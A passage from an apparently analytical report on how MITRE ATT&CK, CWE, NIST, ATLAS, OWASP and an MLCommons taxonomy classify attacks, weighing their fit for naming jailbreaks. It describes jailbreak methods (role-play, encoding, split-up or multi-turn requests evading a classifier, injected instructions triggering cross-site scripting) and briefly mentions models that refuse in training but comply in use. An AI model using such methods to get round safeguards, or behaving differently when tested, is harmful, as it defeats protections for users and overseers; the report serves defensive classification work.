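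The case for the split is that the two call for different responses, as D3 Security, which sells tools for handling security alerts, explains in its post *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026). When an attacker is stealthy, the defences are still running, and the analyst has to pick out the malicious events among thousands of ordinary ones. If the attacker has broken a defence, the analyst first has to contain the damage and check whether the affected tool can still be trusted. The warning sign may be that a tool has stopped sending data, which many security teams aren't set up to notice.

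Sorting techniques by the attacker's intent often serves defenders badly, but here intent mostly matches a difference in what the defender sees and does. MITRE lists some techniques under both tactics because an attacker can hide and break things at the same time.

After the split, Enterprise had 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. The techniques and sub-techniques total 697, more than seven times the number of techniques in the 2015 release. Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, kept the 15 tactics and brought the totals to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also added techniques involving AI, although MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems separately in ATLAS.

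Users had some warning. MITRE had presented the plan at its ATT&CK conference in October 2025, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reported, and it published files showing where each old entry had gone. The work was still considerable for teams that had written their own detection rules. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of one of the products in the study by Virkud and colleagues, sets out the steps:

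1. Find the rules with outdated labels, which the product flags.
2. Deal with the old technique "Impair Defenses" first. MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, and gave its other sub-techniques new numbers.
3. Go through the remaining Defense Evasion rules one by one, and decide whether each detects hiding or breaking. A few belong under other tactics altogether.
4. Correct any saved searches, dashboards and reports that use the old labels.

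The fourth step can make charts of alerts misleading. MITRE gave Stealth the identifier that had belonged to Defense Evasion, TA0005, and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. Elastic's product stores the label with each alert, so relabelling a rule doesn't change its past alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about both hiding and about breaking defenses, mixed with new alerts about hiding alone. A manager looking at a chart of them could mistake a drop in the spring of 2026 for a fall in attacks. Searching for both identifiers mostly fixes the chart, but it misses alerts from rules that moved to other tactics.

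Reusing the number had the advantage of keeping existing searches working. But a search that fails is easier to notice than one that starts counting something else. Anyone starting a new taxonomy would do better to retire a number permanently when its meaning changes.

MITRE's other versioning rules are more careful. Every technique has a two-part version number. A change to its name, scope or tactics raises the first part, and smaller changes, such as new examples or references, raise the second. In its release notes, MITRE also distinguishes revoked entries, which other entries replace, from deprecated ones, which have no replacement. MITRE keeps deprecated entries in its data files, and in ATT&CK version 20 it restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11.

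The catalogue as a whole has a version number too. MITRE's *Version History* keeps copies of old versions of the website, so a reader can check what a label meant on the date of a report. New versions have come out every April and October since 2021, so users can plan for the disruption.

### Why coverage figures mislead

Once a catalogue has numbered entries, people start to count how many a product or security team is said to address. That count, as a share of all the entries, is called coverage. Buyers like it because it reduces a complicated question to a percentage.

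MITRE has warned for years against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Strom and colleagues say that they did not intend it as one and that covering every technique is unrealistic. They give the example of ipconfig, a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they are in, so it falls under the technique "System Network Configuration Discovery". But technicians run it all the time, and an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. It may be enough to log each use for later reference. Even then the technique isn't fully covered, because an intruder can get the same information with a PowerShell command instead.

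In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues compared the labels on 2,251 detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques then in Enterprise. Carbon Black's rules covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%.

Those figures include many rules that the vendors consider unimportant. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules rated as high risk or above, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. (Carbon Black doesn't publish risk scores.) A technique also counts as covered whether it has one rule or many, and the number of rules per technique varied widely. In each product, between 10% and 13% of all techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

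No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these to find out why, and gave some techniques more than one reason. Known detection methods don't work well for 21 of them, which MITRE acknowledges in 14 cases. Thirteen target systems that this kind of product doesn't monitor, and 8 take place somewhere the victim doesn't control, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor could write rules for some of these techniques anyway and raise its score, but customers would get more false alarms.

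The products also often labelled the same threat differently, which is a more serious problem for anyone building a taxonomy. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular malicious program or hacking group, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all the threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

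This comparison somewhat overstates the confusion. A hacking group does many things, so two rules that name the same group may detect different behaviour and deserve different labels. The comparison is also not a proper test of coder agreement, in which people would label identical cases separately. But Virkud and colleagues found disagreement even where the rules detected the same thing. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files its rule under the tactic for controlling a computer remotely, while Splunk uses the tactic for stealing data. Two analysts looking at the same event could therefore reach different conclusions about what the attacker wanted.

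Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable, because the technique descriptions are general enough that more than one can fit the same activity. When they showed their results to MITRE, one staff member suggested that this variation in labeling could even be a good thing. That view is defensible when an experienced analyst uses the label to understand an alert, but much less so when a buyer compares two vendors' percentages, because the vendors may have counted the same ability under different techniques.

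The rule sets date from 2022, so the exact percentages will have changed. The reasons for them probably still apply, since ATT&CK still includes actions that a product can't observe, and one technique can still cover many procedures. Vendors also still quote coverage figures. D3 Security's post on version 19 repeats another vendor's claim that large companies' monitoring systems miss about 79% of the techniques real attackers use, without explaining what counts as missing one.

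Practitioners at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that their customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. It would be easy to make the same mistake with attacks on AI safeguards. Alder could honestly have marked split-up requests as covered, although its retrained classifier missed the uploaded ones. Strom and colleagues ask anyone who maps their defences to ATT&CK to be able to explain which procedures they cover. Trying to explain this would have exposed Alder's gap.

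## How CWE was built, misused and repaired

ATT&CK describes what attackers do, so Alder's engineer could not have learned from an entry in that kind of catalogue that the classifier scored each message by itself. MITRE lists kinds of flaw separately, in CWE. The list has been public since 2006, and people have often assigned its vaguest entries to vulnerabilities when they could have named the exact flaw. Anyone building a taxonomy of attacks on AI safeguards can probably learn more from this misuse, and from MITRE's attempts to stop it, than from the entries.

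### From 1,500 examples to 956 weaknesses

By the mid-2000s, people could use a CVE number to refer to a particular flaw in a particular product, but they had no consistent way to describe the kind of mistake that caused it. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, similar problems went by different names, and some descriptions covered the method of attack or the damage instead of the condition that made the attack possible.

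MITRE's first remedy was PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which sorted more than 1,500 real CVE records into about 290 types. The compilers went through every issue labeled "other", a good place to look for missing classes. *Certifying Applications for Known Security Weaknesses* (Martin, 2007) lists what made the sorting difficult. Some flaws existed only because of other flaws, some had several causes, and the compilers had to work to separate attacks from vulnerabilities.

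Another source was Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a taxonomy of coding errors for teaching developers, which Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw presented at a NIST workshop in November 2005. As MITRE's *Sources* page explains, a simple set of categories can help developers recognise errors while still writing the software.

MITRE published the first draft of CWE in March 2006, and PLOVER supplied much of its content, according to Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007). Version 1.0 followed in September 2008. MITRE announced version 5.0 in *News & Events* (2026) on October 28, 2026. That version has 956 weaknesses, more than three times the number of types in PLOVER.

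### One flaw at four levels

CWE's weaknesses come in four levels of abstraction. From the broadest to the narrowest, they are pillar, class, base and variant. In 2023, the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, disclosed that it could write past the end of a block of memory. That flaw, CVE-2023-38545, fits an entry at every level:

- **Pillar:** CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime. This covers mishandling of almost anything a program creates, uses and releases.
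- **Class:** CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer. The program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for the purpose. (Another class, CWE-118, sits between this one and the pillar.)
- **Base:** CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write. The program writes outside that memory.
- **Variant:** CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow. The memory is in the heap, the area from which a program requests space while it runs.

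A programmer who knows only that a flaw belongs to CWE-664 has almost no idea how to fix it, while one who knows it belongs to CWE-787 can start by checking lengths before writing to memory. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), MITRE recommends using a base or variant whenever possible. A class is acceptable if nothing more specific is accurate, and a pillar is rarely useful.

People don't always choose the same level. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds CWE labels to CVE records, filed the curl flaw under CWE-787. The software company Red Hat filed it under CWE-119. Both labels are correct, but someone searching for only one of them would find the flaw in only one of the two databases.

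### The same entries, arranged for different people

CWE also has *views*, which select or arrange its entries for different users. The Research Concepts view, which the chain above comes from, sorts weaknesses by behaviour. The Software Development view groups them around ideas that programmers already use. Seven Pernicious Kingdoms remains available as its own view, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has others for mobile applications, AI products and particular programming languages.

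An entry keeps its number in every view, so a researcher and a programmer can browse the list in different orders and still mean the same thing by CWE-787. This is an attractive way to serve several kinds of users, because they only have to agree on the entries, not on how to arrange them. The entries still need to be written from a consistent viewpoint.

The NVD normally uses a view called Simplified Mapping, with only 130 weaknesses. A shorter list is easier for analysts to work with, but it loses detail. CWE-122 isn't on it, for example, so the NVD records a heap overflow as an out-of-bounds write.

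### Labels that describe the damage

Two of the most misused entries are CWE-20 (Improper Input Validation) and CWE-200 (Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor). Many attacks involve sending a program input it should have rejected, and many end with the attacker learning a secret, so an analyst in a hurry can nearly always justify one of the two labels.

In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example from this year. A program encrypted messages using a method that needs a different number, called a nonce, for every message under the same key. The program picked nonces at random, so it could use one twice, and an attacker who caught a repeat could recover a secret key and forge messages. The flaw is nonce reuse, which has its own entry, CWE-323. The NVD labelled it CWE-200 because a key leaked, even though its own description mentions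 the reuse. Anyone searching for CWE-323 to study nonce mistakes would miss this case.

A vague label is sometimes the right one. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) compares two flaws that the NVD placed in the class CWE-119. The class was a sensible choice for the first flaw, because the public record had no code and few details. The second had enough information to identify a particular kind of overflow, which the label left out.

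Nong and colleagues built a tool from language models to find out how common bad labels are. The tool reads a vulnerability's description, its patch and the surrounding code, then assigns the vulnerability a weakness. They ran it on 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software from 2017 to 2026.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The NVD's label matched the tool's | 49.70% |
| The labels differed, but the NVD's was defensible | 31.37% |
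| The evidence contradicted the NVD's label | 3.63% |
| The tool was wrong and the NVD right | 15.30% |

So the labels are imprecise much more often than they are false. Two of the researchers checked all 564 apparent contradictions by hand and confirmed 434, about 2.8% of the whole sample. The first row makes the NVD look somewhat worse than it is, because the tool could choose only entries that MITRE allows for labelling, so CWE-20 and CWE-200 never counted as a match. The tool also chose the right weakness in only 85 of 100 test cases, and it probably does worse on hard cases, because the researchers had kept only those whose correct label was clear to both of them.

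Anyone writing class definitions can learn from the confirmed errors. The largest group, 23.1% of them, came from confusing the flaw with its consequence. This mistake is easy to make because CVE records tend to describe what an attacker can achieve, while the evidence for the flaw itself is often only in the patch. The NVD labelled critical vulnerabilities no more accurately than medium ones.

### Telling people which entries not to use

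MITRE's main repair was to attach a mapping note to each entry, recommending whether to use it for labelling real vulnerabilities. The note has one of four values:

- **Allowed:** the entry is specific enough to use.
- **Allowed-with-Review:** it may be right, but the analyst should first look for something better.
- **Discouraged:** it is usually too broad, or people often misuse it. CWE-20 and CWE-200 are both in this group.
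- **Prohibited:** nobody should use it for a real vulnerability. Views have CWE numbers too, and MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for Seven Pernicious Kingdoms has this note, since an arrangement of flaws is not itself a flaw.

This is a good compromise for a catalogue already in use. Deleting CWE-20 would have broken every old record that cites it, and the entry is still useful as a parent for narrower ones.

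There is some evidence that the notes work. Discouraged entries fell from 10.19% of the labels counted in MITRE's 2024 Top 25, its annual list of weaknesses, to 5.42% in 2025. MITRE calls this a marked improvement. It changed its counting method between the two lists, but says the share also fell under the old method. But entries marked Allowed-with-Review rose from 7.48% to 15.40%, so the combined share of the two categories rose from about 18% to 21%. Some labellers may have switched from discouraged entries to Allowed-with-Review ones.

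Many people ignore the notes or haven't read them. Nong and colleagues found that discouraged and prohibited entries made up over 16% of the assignments in their sample. For the 2025 list, automated checks flagged 9,468 of 39,080 vulnerability records as possibly having a poor label, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). MITRE used a language model to suggest more specific labels for the flagged records and asked the organisations that had published those records to review them, but got answers on only 26%.

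CWE 5.0 goes further and changes the structure of the entries. An entry can now record which aspects of a flaw it covers, such as a behaviour or a type of resource, and which of these distinguish it from its parent. MITRE has also added a way to record that two entries overlap, and renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes. These changes can break other people's software, so MITRE is publishing a parallel edition in the old format while users adapt. A new taxonomy could adopt this structure and terminology from the start.

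### How often two organisations agree

Hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can publish CVE records. Many are software vendors that label flaws in their own products. When the NVD labels the same flaw, the two labels often differ. *Unveiling Hidden Links* examined vulnerabilities labelled by both the NVD and Red Hat, and found that the two had assigned different CWE entries to 44.3% of them.

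That figure counts a parent and its child as a disagreement, as in the curl case. The NVD's own comparisons are more lenient and count a match if a CNA chooses CWE-122 and the NVD chooses its parent, CWE-787. Even so, in NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), the NVD and the security company VulnCheck agreed on only 25 of 42 labels, or 59.5%. In an older comparison, NVD's *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 05/08/2021* (2021), the NVD agreed with CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, on 21 of 44. These samples are small, but the labellers were professionals using a mature list with written definitions. A new scheme for AI attacks is unlikely to do better at first.

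Some of the disagreements look reasonable. For two flaws, VulnCheck chose CWE-59, where a program follows a link to the wrong file, while the NVD chose CWE-22, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. A single flaw can easily involve both weaknesses.

### Why vendors started naming causes

The NVD did much to spread CWE, because anyone who downloaded its vulnerability data also got CWE labels. Tool makers were also involved early. MITRE collected material from sixteen tool and knowledge sources while drafting the list, and hoped it would give buyers a common baseline for tools that check code. A CWE number lets a buyer see whether two tools check for the same flaw.

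Vendors have also been under some pressure to name the causes of their own flaws. The NVD grades each CNA on how often its labels match the NVD's on the last 40 vulnerabilities, and the top grade requires a match at least 95% of the time. This encourages CNAs to submit labels, but it rewards agreement with the NVD even when the NVD is wrong. Nong and colleagues describe a flaw that the CNA correctly labelled as improper authentication but the NVD labelled as missing authentication. The CNA would lose a point for that mismatch.

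Governments also have reason to want causes named. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source instead of leaving defenders to cope with the results. Vendors are doing more of the labelling, though it is hard to say how much each of these pressures has contributed. The publishing CNA supplied a CWE label for 53% of the records behind the 2024 Top 25 and 67% of those behind the 2025 list.

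### The Top 25 and its arithmetic

The Top 25 gets CWE into the news and into vendors' plans. MITRE ranks a weakness by how common it is and how severe the resulting vulnerabilities are on average, using CVSS scores. It first puts both figures on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Frequency = (number of vulnerabilities with this weakness − lowest number for any weakness) ÷ (highest number − lowest number)
- Severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)
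- Danger score = frequency × severity × 100

Suppose the number of vulnerabilities per weakness ranges from 1 to 1,001 and severity scores range from 2 to 10. A weakness with 501 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 7 gets 0.5 for frequency and 0.625 for severity, so its danger score is 31.25. Because the formula multiplies the two figures, a weakness has to score fairly high on both to rank high.

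The latest list is MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The last column shows how many vulnerabilities with each weakness are in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Rank | Weakness | 2024 rank | Known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 4 | 0 |
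| 4 | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | Use after free (CWE-416) | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | OS command injection (CWE-78) | 7 | 20 |
| 10 | Code injection (CWE-94) | 11 | 7 |
| 11 | Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | – | 0 |
| 12 | Unrestricted upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) | 10 | 4 |
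| 13 | NULL pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 21 | 0 |
| 14 | Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | – | 4 |
| 15 | Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 16 | 11 |
| 16 | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | – | 6 |
| 17 | Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 18 | 4 |
| 18 | Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 12 | 2 |
| 19 | Improper access control (CWE-284) | – | 1 |
| 20 | Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 17 | 1 |
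| 21 | Missing authentication for critical function (CWE-306) | 25 | 11 |
| 22 | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 19 | 0 |
| 23 | Command injection (CWE-77) | 13 | 2 |
| 24 | Authorization bypass through user-controlled key (CWE-639) | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 26 | 0 |

The formula does not account for whether anyone exploits a weakness. Cross-site request forgery ranks third with no known exploited vulnerabilities, while OS command injection has the most and ranks ninth.

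The ranking also depends on how finely people label vulnerabilities. Until 2025, MITRE moved every label to the nearest entry in the NVD's 130-weakness view before counting, so the three buffer overflows without a 2024 rank were not counted separately. When it stopped doing this, some broad entries no longer included vulnerabilities labeled with narrower ones. CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 vulnerabilities in the new count and would have had 633 with its children included. It fell off the list, but this doesn't necessarily mean that programmers had become better at managing privileges. A ranking of jailbreak classes would have the same problem whenever its steward split or merged a class.

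### The flaw to fix and the behaviour to catch

SQL injection is second on this list but has no entry of its own in ATT&CK, because CWE separates flaws that need different repairs, while ATT&CK separates behaviours that defenders can detect differently.

Conversely, process injection is a technique in ATT&CK, but there may be no flaw for a programmer to fix, because the attacker may be using the operating system as its designers intended.

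A defender of AI models needs both kinds of entry, as Alder's engineer did. But software flaws can usually be found in the code, and it isn't obvious that every jailbreak has an identifiable flaw behind it.

### Whether a failure to refuse has a root cause

MITRE's anniversary history describes a weakness as the underlying condition that made a vulnerability possible, and prevention as changing something so that the same kind of weakness doesn't recur. Many attacks on safeguards have a root cause that fits this description. Alder's classifier is one example. Nong and colleagues describe a real one, in which an application displayed a model's answers on a web page without removing any code they contained. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, the model would repeat them in its answer, and the user's browser would run them. The attack used prompt injection to exploit a cross-site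 scripting flaw, which programmers already know how to repair.

The harder case is when a model answers a question it should have refused, such as the request for hacking instructions presented as part of a thriller, and no other component is at fault.

This arguably has a root cause too. NIST's two explanations are that refusing conflicts with something else the model has learned, or that safety training seldom included requests in this form. Both describe conditions in the model rather than tricks in the prompt, and both can recur across models from different companies. The repairs would differ, since a developer can add the missing kinds of request to the training data but has to resolve a conflict by changing what the training rewards. A CWE entry doesn't have to involve a faulty line of code, either. One new entry, CWE-1461, covers security-relevant differences between how a hardware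 design behaves in simulation and how it behaves once built. A model that refuses in training and complies in use is at least a similar problem.

The main objection is that nobody can check which mistake an attack exploits. When people disagree about a software flaw, they can look at the code and the patch, and Nong and colleagues treated the patch as the best evidence. Retraining a model changes a huge number of weights at once, and a developer can't tell from them which mistake the training corrected. Both of NIST's explanations fit the thriller example, because staying in character conflicts with refusing, and fiction may also have been rare in the safety training. The xterm flaw was ambiguous too, with four possible classes, but everyone could agree on what the program had done.

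Some proposed causes also explain very little. "Insufficient refusal training" means little more than that the model didn't refuse, which repeats the CWE-200 mistake of labelling a flaw by its result. Every jailbreak may well be possible because safety training leaves the model's underlying capability intact, but classifying by that cause would put all jailbreaks in a single class, as uninformative as a pillar.

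Refusals depend on policy, since an answer can be a breach in one account and normal service in another. This is a weaker objection, because CWE lists missing authorization, which also depends on each product's rules about who may do what. Flaws that depend on policy do seem harder to label. Nong and colleagues' tool was wrong about roughly half of the authorization errors in their sample, compared with about 15% of all the flaws.

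For now, the sceptics have the better case about the model itself. NIST's explanations are plausible as broad classes, but nobody yet has a reliable way to assign individual jailbreaks to them, let alone to anything narrower. A proposed cause would deserve its own entry if predictions based on it turned out to be right. Suppose a developer blames a jailbreak on a lack of refusal examples in one language. Plain requests in that language should then succeed too, even without role-play. Adding refusal examples in that language on some topics should also make the model refuse on other topics. If it refuses only on the topics it was trained on, the developer has blocked some requests without showing why the others succeed.

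Until there are more tests like this, a taxonomy should let people leave the cause blank and say why. The NVD has two labels for this, one for vulnerabilities with too little information and one for weaknesses outside the subset of CWE it uses. The distinction is worth keeping because jailbreaks with unknown causes need research, while those with known causes but no matching entry need new entries.

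## Deciding whether to adopt an existing public catalogue of AI attacks

Anyone who needs names for attacks on AI safeguards could save a lot of work by using an existing list. Standards bodies and open communities offer five candidates: NIST's taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS, OWASP's lists of leading risks, the AI entries in CWE, and a jailbreak taxonomy published in February 2026 by MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The first four each have roughly one entry for all jailbreaks. The MLCommons taxonomy has seventeen, but it leaves out any attack that takes more than one message.

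The Alder case, in which a request is split across a long conversation or uploaded files, is a convenient test for all five. A useful catalogue would have an entry narrow enough for Alder's engineer to find the university's paper from the tester's report.

### NIST's single number for eleven kinds of attack

NIST AI 100-2 E2025 is voluntary guidance meant to provide a common language that other standards and practice guides can build on. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

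The index of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy lists 13 numbered attacks on generative AI. Jailbreaks belong under "misuse", the heading for attacks that get around limits on what a model will produce. That heading has only one entry, NISTAML.018, which also appears under the headings for disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing private information, so citing it doesn't identify the attacker's goal.

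The text behind the number is much richer. NIST describes at least eleven ways to carry out such an attack:

- searching automatically for text that triggers compliance
- dictating how the answer begins
- telling the model not to refuse
- demanding an unusual style
- role-play
- encoding the request
- altering its characters
- altering its words, for example with synonyms or by breaking them up
- translating it into a less common language
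- having another model write and refine the jailbreak
- escalating gradually over several turns

These need different defences. An input filter has to decode an encoded request before checking it, and has to check several messages together to detect gradual escalation. Alder's engineer would have learned hardly more from a report labelled NISTAML.018 than from the tester's "prompt injection". In fact, the index calls the entry "Prompt Injection", although the section it points to is titled "Direct Prompting Attacks".

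NIST also describes "fine-tuning circumvention", retraining a model until it stops refusing, but it has no number in the index, so anyone using the index to log attacks would have to invent one.

A team from NIST, industry, academia and the UK AI Security Institute chose the taxonomy's entries by reviewing the literature, consulting experts and taking comments on a draft. Editions came out in 2024 and March 2025, and the document describes no procedure for adding a new attack between editions. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index and left it for a future revision. Other documents about AI attacks cite the taxonomy, but a security team sorting its reports by it would be stronger evidence of use.

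### ATLAS has grown mostly around agents

ATLAS applies the structure of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems, sorting them by the attacker's immediate goal and then by technique. MITRE and Microsoft launched it in 2020, and MITRE extended it to language models in November 2023, according to *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities* (Livesay, 2023).

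MITRE ATLAS is growing fast. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in October 2025, then 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques a month later. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives roughly 101 techniques for the May 2026 release, or about 170 entries including sub-techniques.

Little of this growth seems to concern jailbreaks. Most of the entries MITRE added in October 2025 cover attacks involving AI agents, such as finding credentials in an agent's configuration or using its tools to send data out. One new entry covers a prompt injection that waits for a trigger. At the end of 2025, ATLAS had a single technique called "LLM Jailbreak", for crafted prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Role-play, encoded requests and Alder's split-up request fit it equally well.

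The emphasis on agents may partly reflect who contributes. Companies can propose entries, and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says its contributions shaped several of the agent techniques. Vendors know most about the attacks they sell protection against, which makes them useful contributors, but their proposals are unlikely to cover the field evenly.

ATLAS has the best evidence of active users among the catalogues made for AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which runs research projects with member companies, names sixteen companies that contributed to its latest round of work on ATLAS, including Microsoft and five banks. That round added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. The Center also used ATLAS in its investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight,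 to map attack patterns and find the techniques attackers most depended on. The consultancy Thoughtworks is more cautious. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) rates the catalogue "Assess", meaning worth exploring, and suggests it for threat modelling.

MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, which suits a fast-moving field but means that anything built on it soon goes out of date. The red-teaming firm Gray Swan published *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) in February to show which techniques its products address. The map uses an October 2025 version with 66 techniques, so it was at least 18 techniques behind when it was published. CyberDefenders sensibly advises people to cite a release rather than a fixed number of techniques.

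### OWASP's lists and CWE's AI entries

OWASP ranks risks so that developers know what to worry about first. It has one top-ten list for applications built on language models, with editions in 2023, 2024 and August 2026, and another for agent applications, first published in December 2025. Volunteers from the security community choose the entries.

Prompt injection is the top risk in both the August edition and the one before it, and the earlier edition explicitly counted jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to have worked on the top risk after dealing with only jailbreaks or only other prompt injections. The first entry in the agent list is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

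*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the MLCommons taxonomy. The paper classes both OWASP's and NIST's work as "risk-centric". It describes such frameworks as useful for risk registers, audits and explaining problems to non-technical people, but too coarse for sorting individual prompts. MLCommons had an interest in promoting its own taxonomy, but the entry counts support the criticism.

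CWE classifies flaws, so jailbreak methods fall outside its scope. Its closest entry is CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, which covers products that build a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the developer's instructions. A neighbouring entry, CWE-1426, covers failure to check a generative model's output.

CWE-1427 is a good label for many prompt injections. It also fits attacks in which a user overrides a developer's instructions, whether by role-play, encoding or telling the model to ignore them. It fits badly when the user defeats the model's own refusal training, because there may be no badly built prompt to repair. It also doesn't describe the flaw in Alder's classifier. CWE-693, the general entry for a failed protection mechanism, would cover that flaw, but as a pillar, it is too broad to guide a repair.

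CWE has by far the most established users of the five catalogues, including the NVD. A defender should use it for any part of an attack that exploits an ordinary software flaw.

### Why MLCommons fixed its classes before choosing attacks

MLCommons needed a taxonomy to decide which attacks to put in a benchmark. The first version of its jailbreak benchmark, in October 2025, grouped attacks under descriptive labels. Users then had trouble telling which kinds of manipulation a model resisted and whether a failure on one harmful topic would carry over to others.

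There are endless ways to word a jailbreak, so every benchmark is a sample. If nobody has sorted the attacks into categories beforehand, well-known ones such as role-play templates tend to dominate the sample, and a change in the mix of attacks can look like a change in the models. In the October 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% for the least effective category. At those rates, a test made up of 80% role-play and template attacks and 20% attacks from the least effective category would produce unsafe answers about 31% of the time. Reversing the proportions would lower the rate to about 17% with the same models.

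Defining the attack classes first also makes it easier for an auditor to check a claim of coverage, because the auditor can see which classes have no test. This is harder to do with an unclassified set of prompts, even a large one.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues adapted the method of Nickerson and colleagues. Their eleven stages come down to this:

1. **Set the scope and the meta-characteristic.** Every class has to describe how an attacker changes a single prompt to make a model violate its safety limits. The harm sought and the attacker's motive play no part.
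2. **Collect attacks.** The team searched English-language papers and practitioners' lists from 2015 to 2025, and kept sources detailed enough to show how an attack works. A separate rule admits attacks that get substantial press coverage, spread rapidly among practitioners or attract interest from standards bodies.
3. **Draft a tree from theory.** It began with four families, each divided further by one stated criterion at a time.
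4. **Place every attack in exactly one leaf,** the narrowest kind of class, according to its dominant mechanism. The team flagged attacks that fitted two leaves or none, and leaves that had become catch-alls. It tried tightening the definitions first, and split or merged classes only if that failed.
5. **Place them all again after every change,** until the tree meets stopping conditions much like Nickerson's.
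6. **Write the labelling rules.** Each division gets a sentence naming the cue that decides it, and each leaf gets an example and notes on what belongs there.

The result has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves:

| Family | What the attacker does to the prompt | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; perturbations designed for reuse |
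| Encoding Abuse | Hides the request in a code, unusual symbols or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a part | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition & Ordering | Arranges the parts so that the harmful one stands out less | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

This taxonomy improves on having a single entry for everything. It has one viewpoint and a stated reason for every division, which few of the others have. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues compare their taxonomy with eight research schemes on six requirements, including covering only prompts and assigning each prompt to a single leaf category. Theirs meets all six, and no other meets more than three. But they chose the requirements to suit their own benchmark, so the result mostly shows that the taxonomy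 does what they designed it to do.

Some categories still look difficult to tell apart. The paper puts look-alike Unicode characters under Perturbation, although Encoding Abuse has a category named for Unicode tricks. The request for hacking instructions in a thriller could count as role-play because it uses a story, or as content framing because it wraps a harmful request in a harmless scenario. An analyst would need the labelling rules to choose.

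Maple, Tapwal and colleagues label a prompt that combines methods by its dominant method. For now, they leave out prompts with no clearly dominant method. This keeps the statistics clean, but a company that receives such an attack still has to classify it.

The taxonomy's scope is the bigger problem for defenders. It excludes attacks over several turns, instructions hidden in uploaded documents, retraining, and attacks that use more than one language. It has a category for a request split into fragments within one message, but not for Alder's attack, which spread the fragments over a conversation. The definitions also need care, because MLCommons treats jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. Willison objected to the same arrangement in NIST's earlier edition.

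### What a shared taxonomy does for comparability

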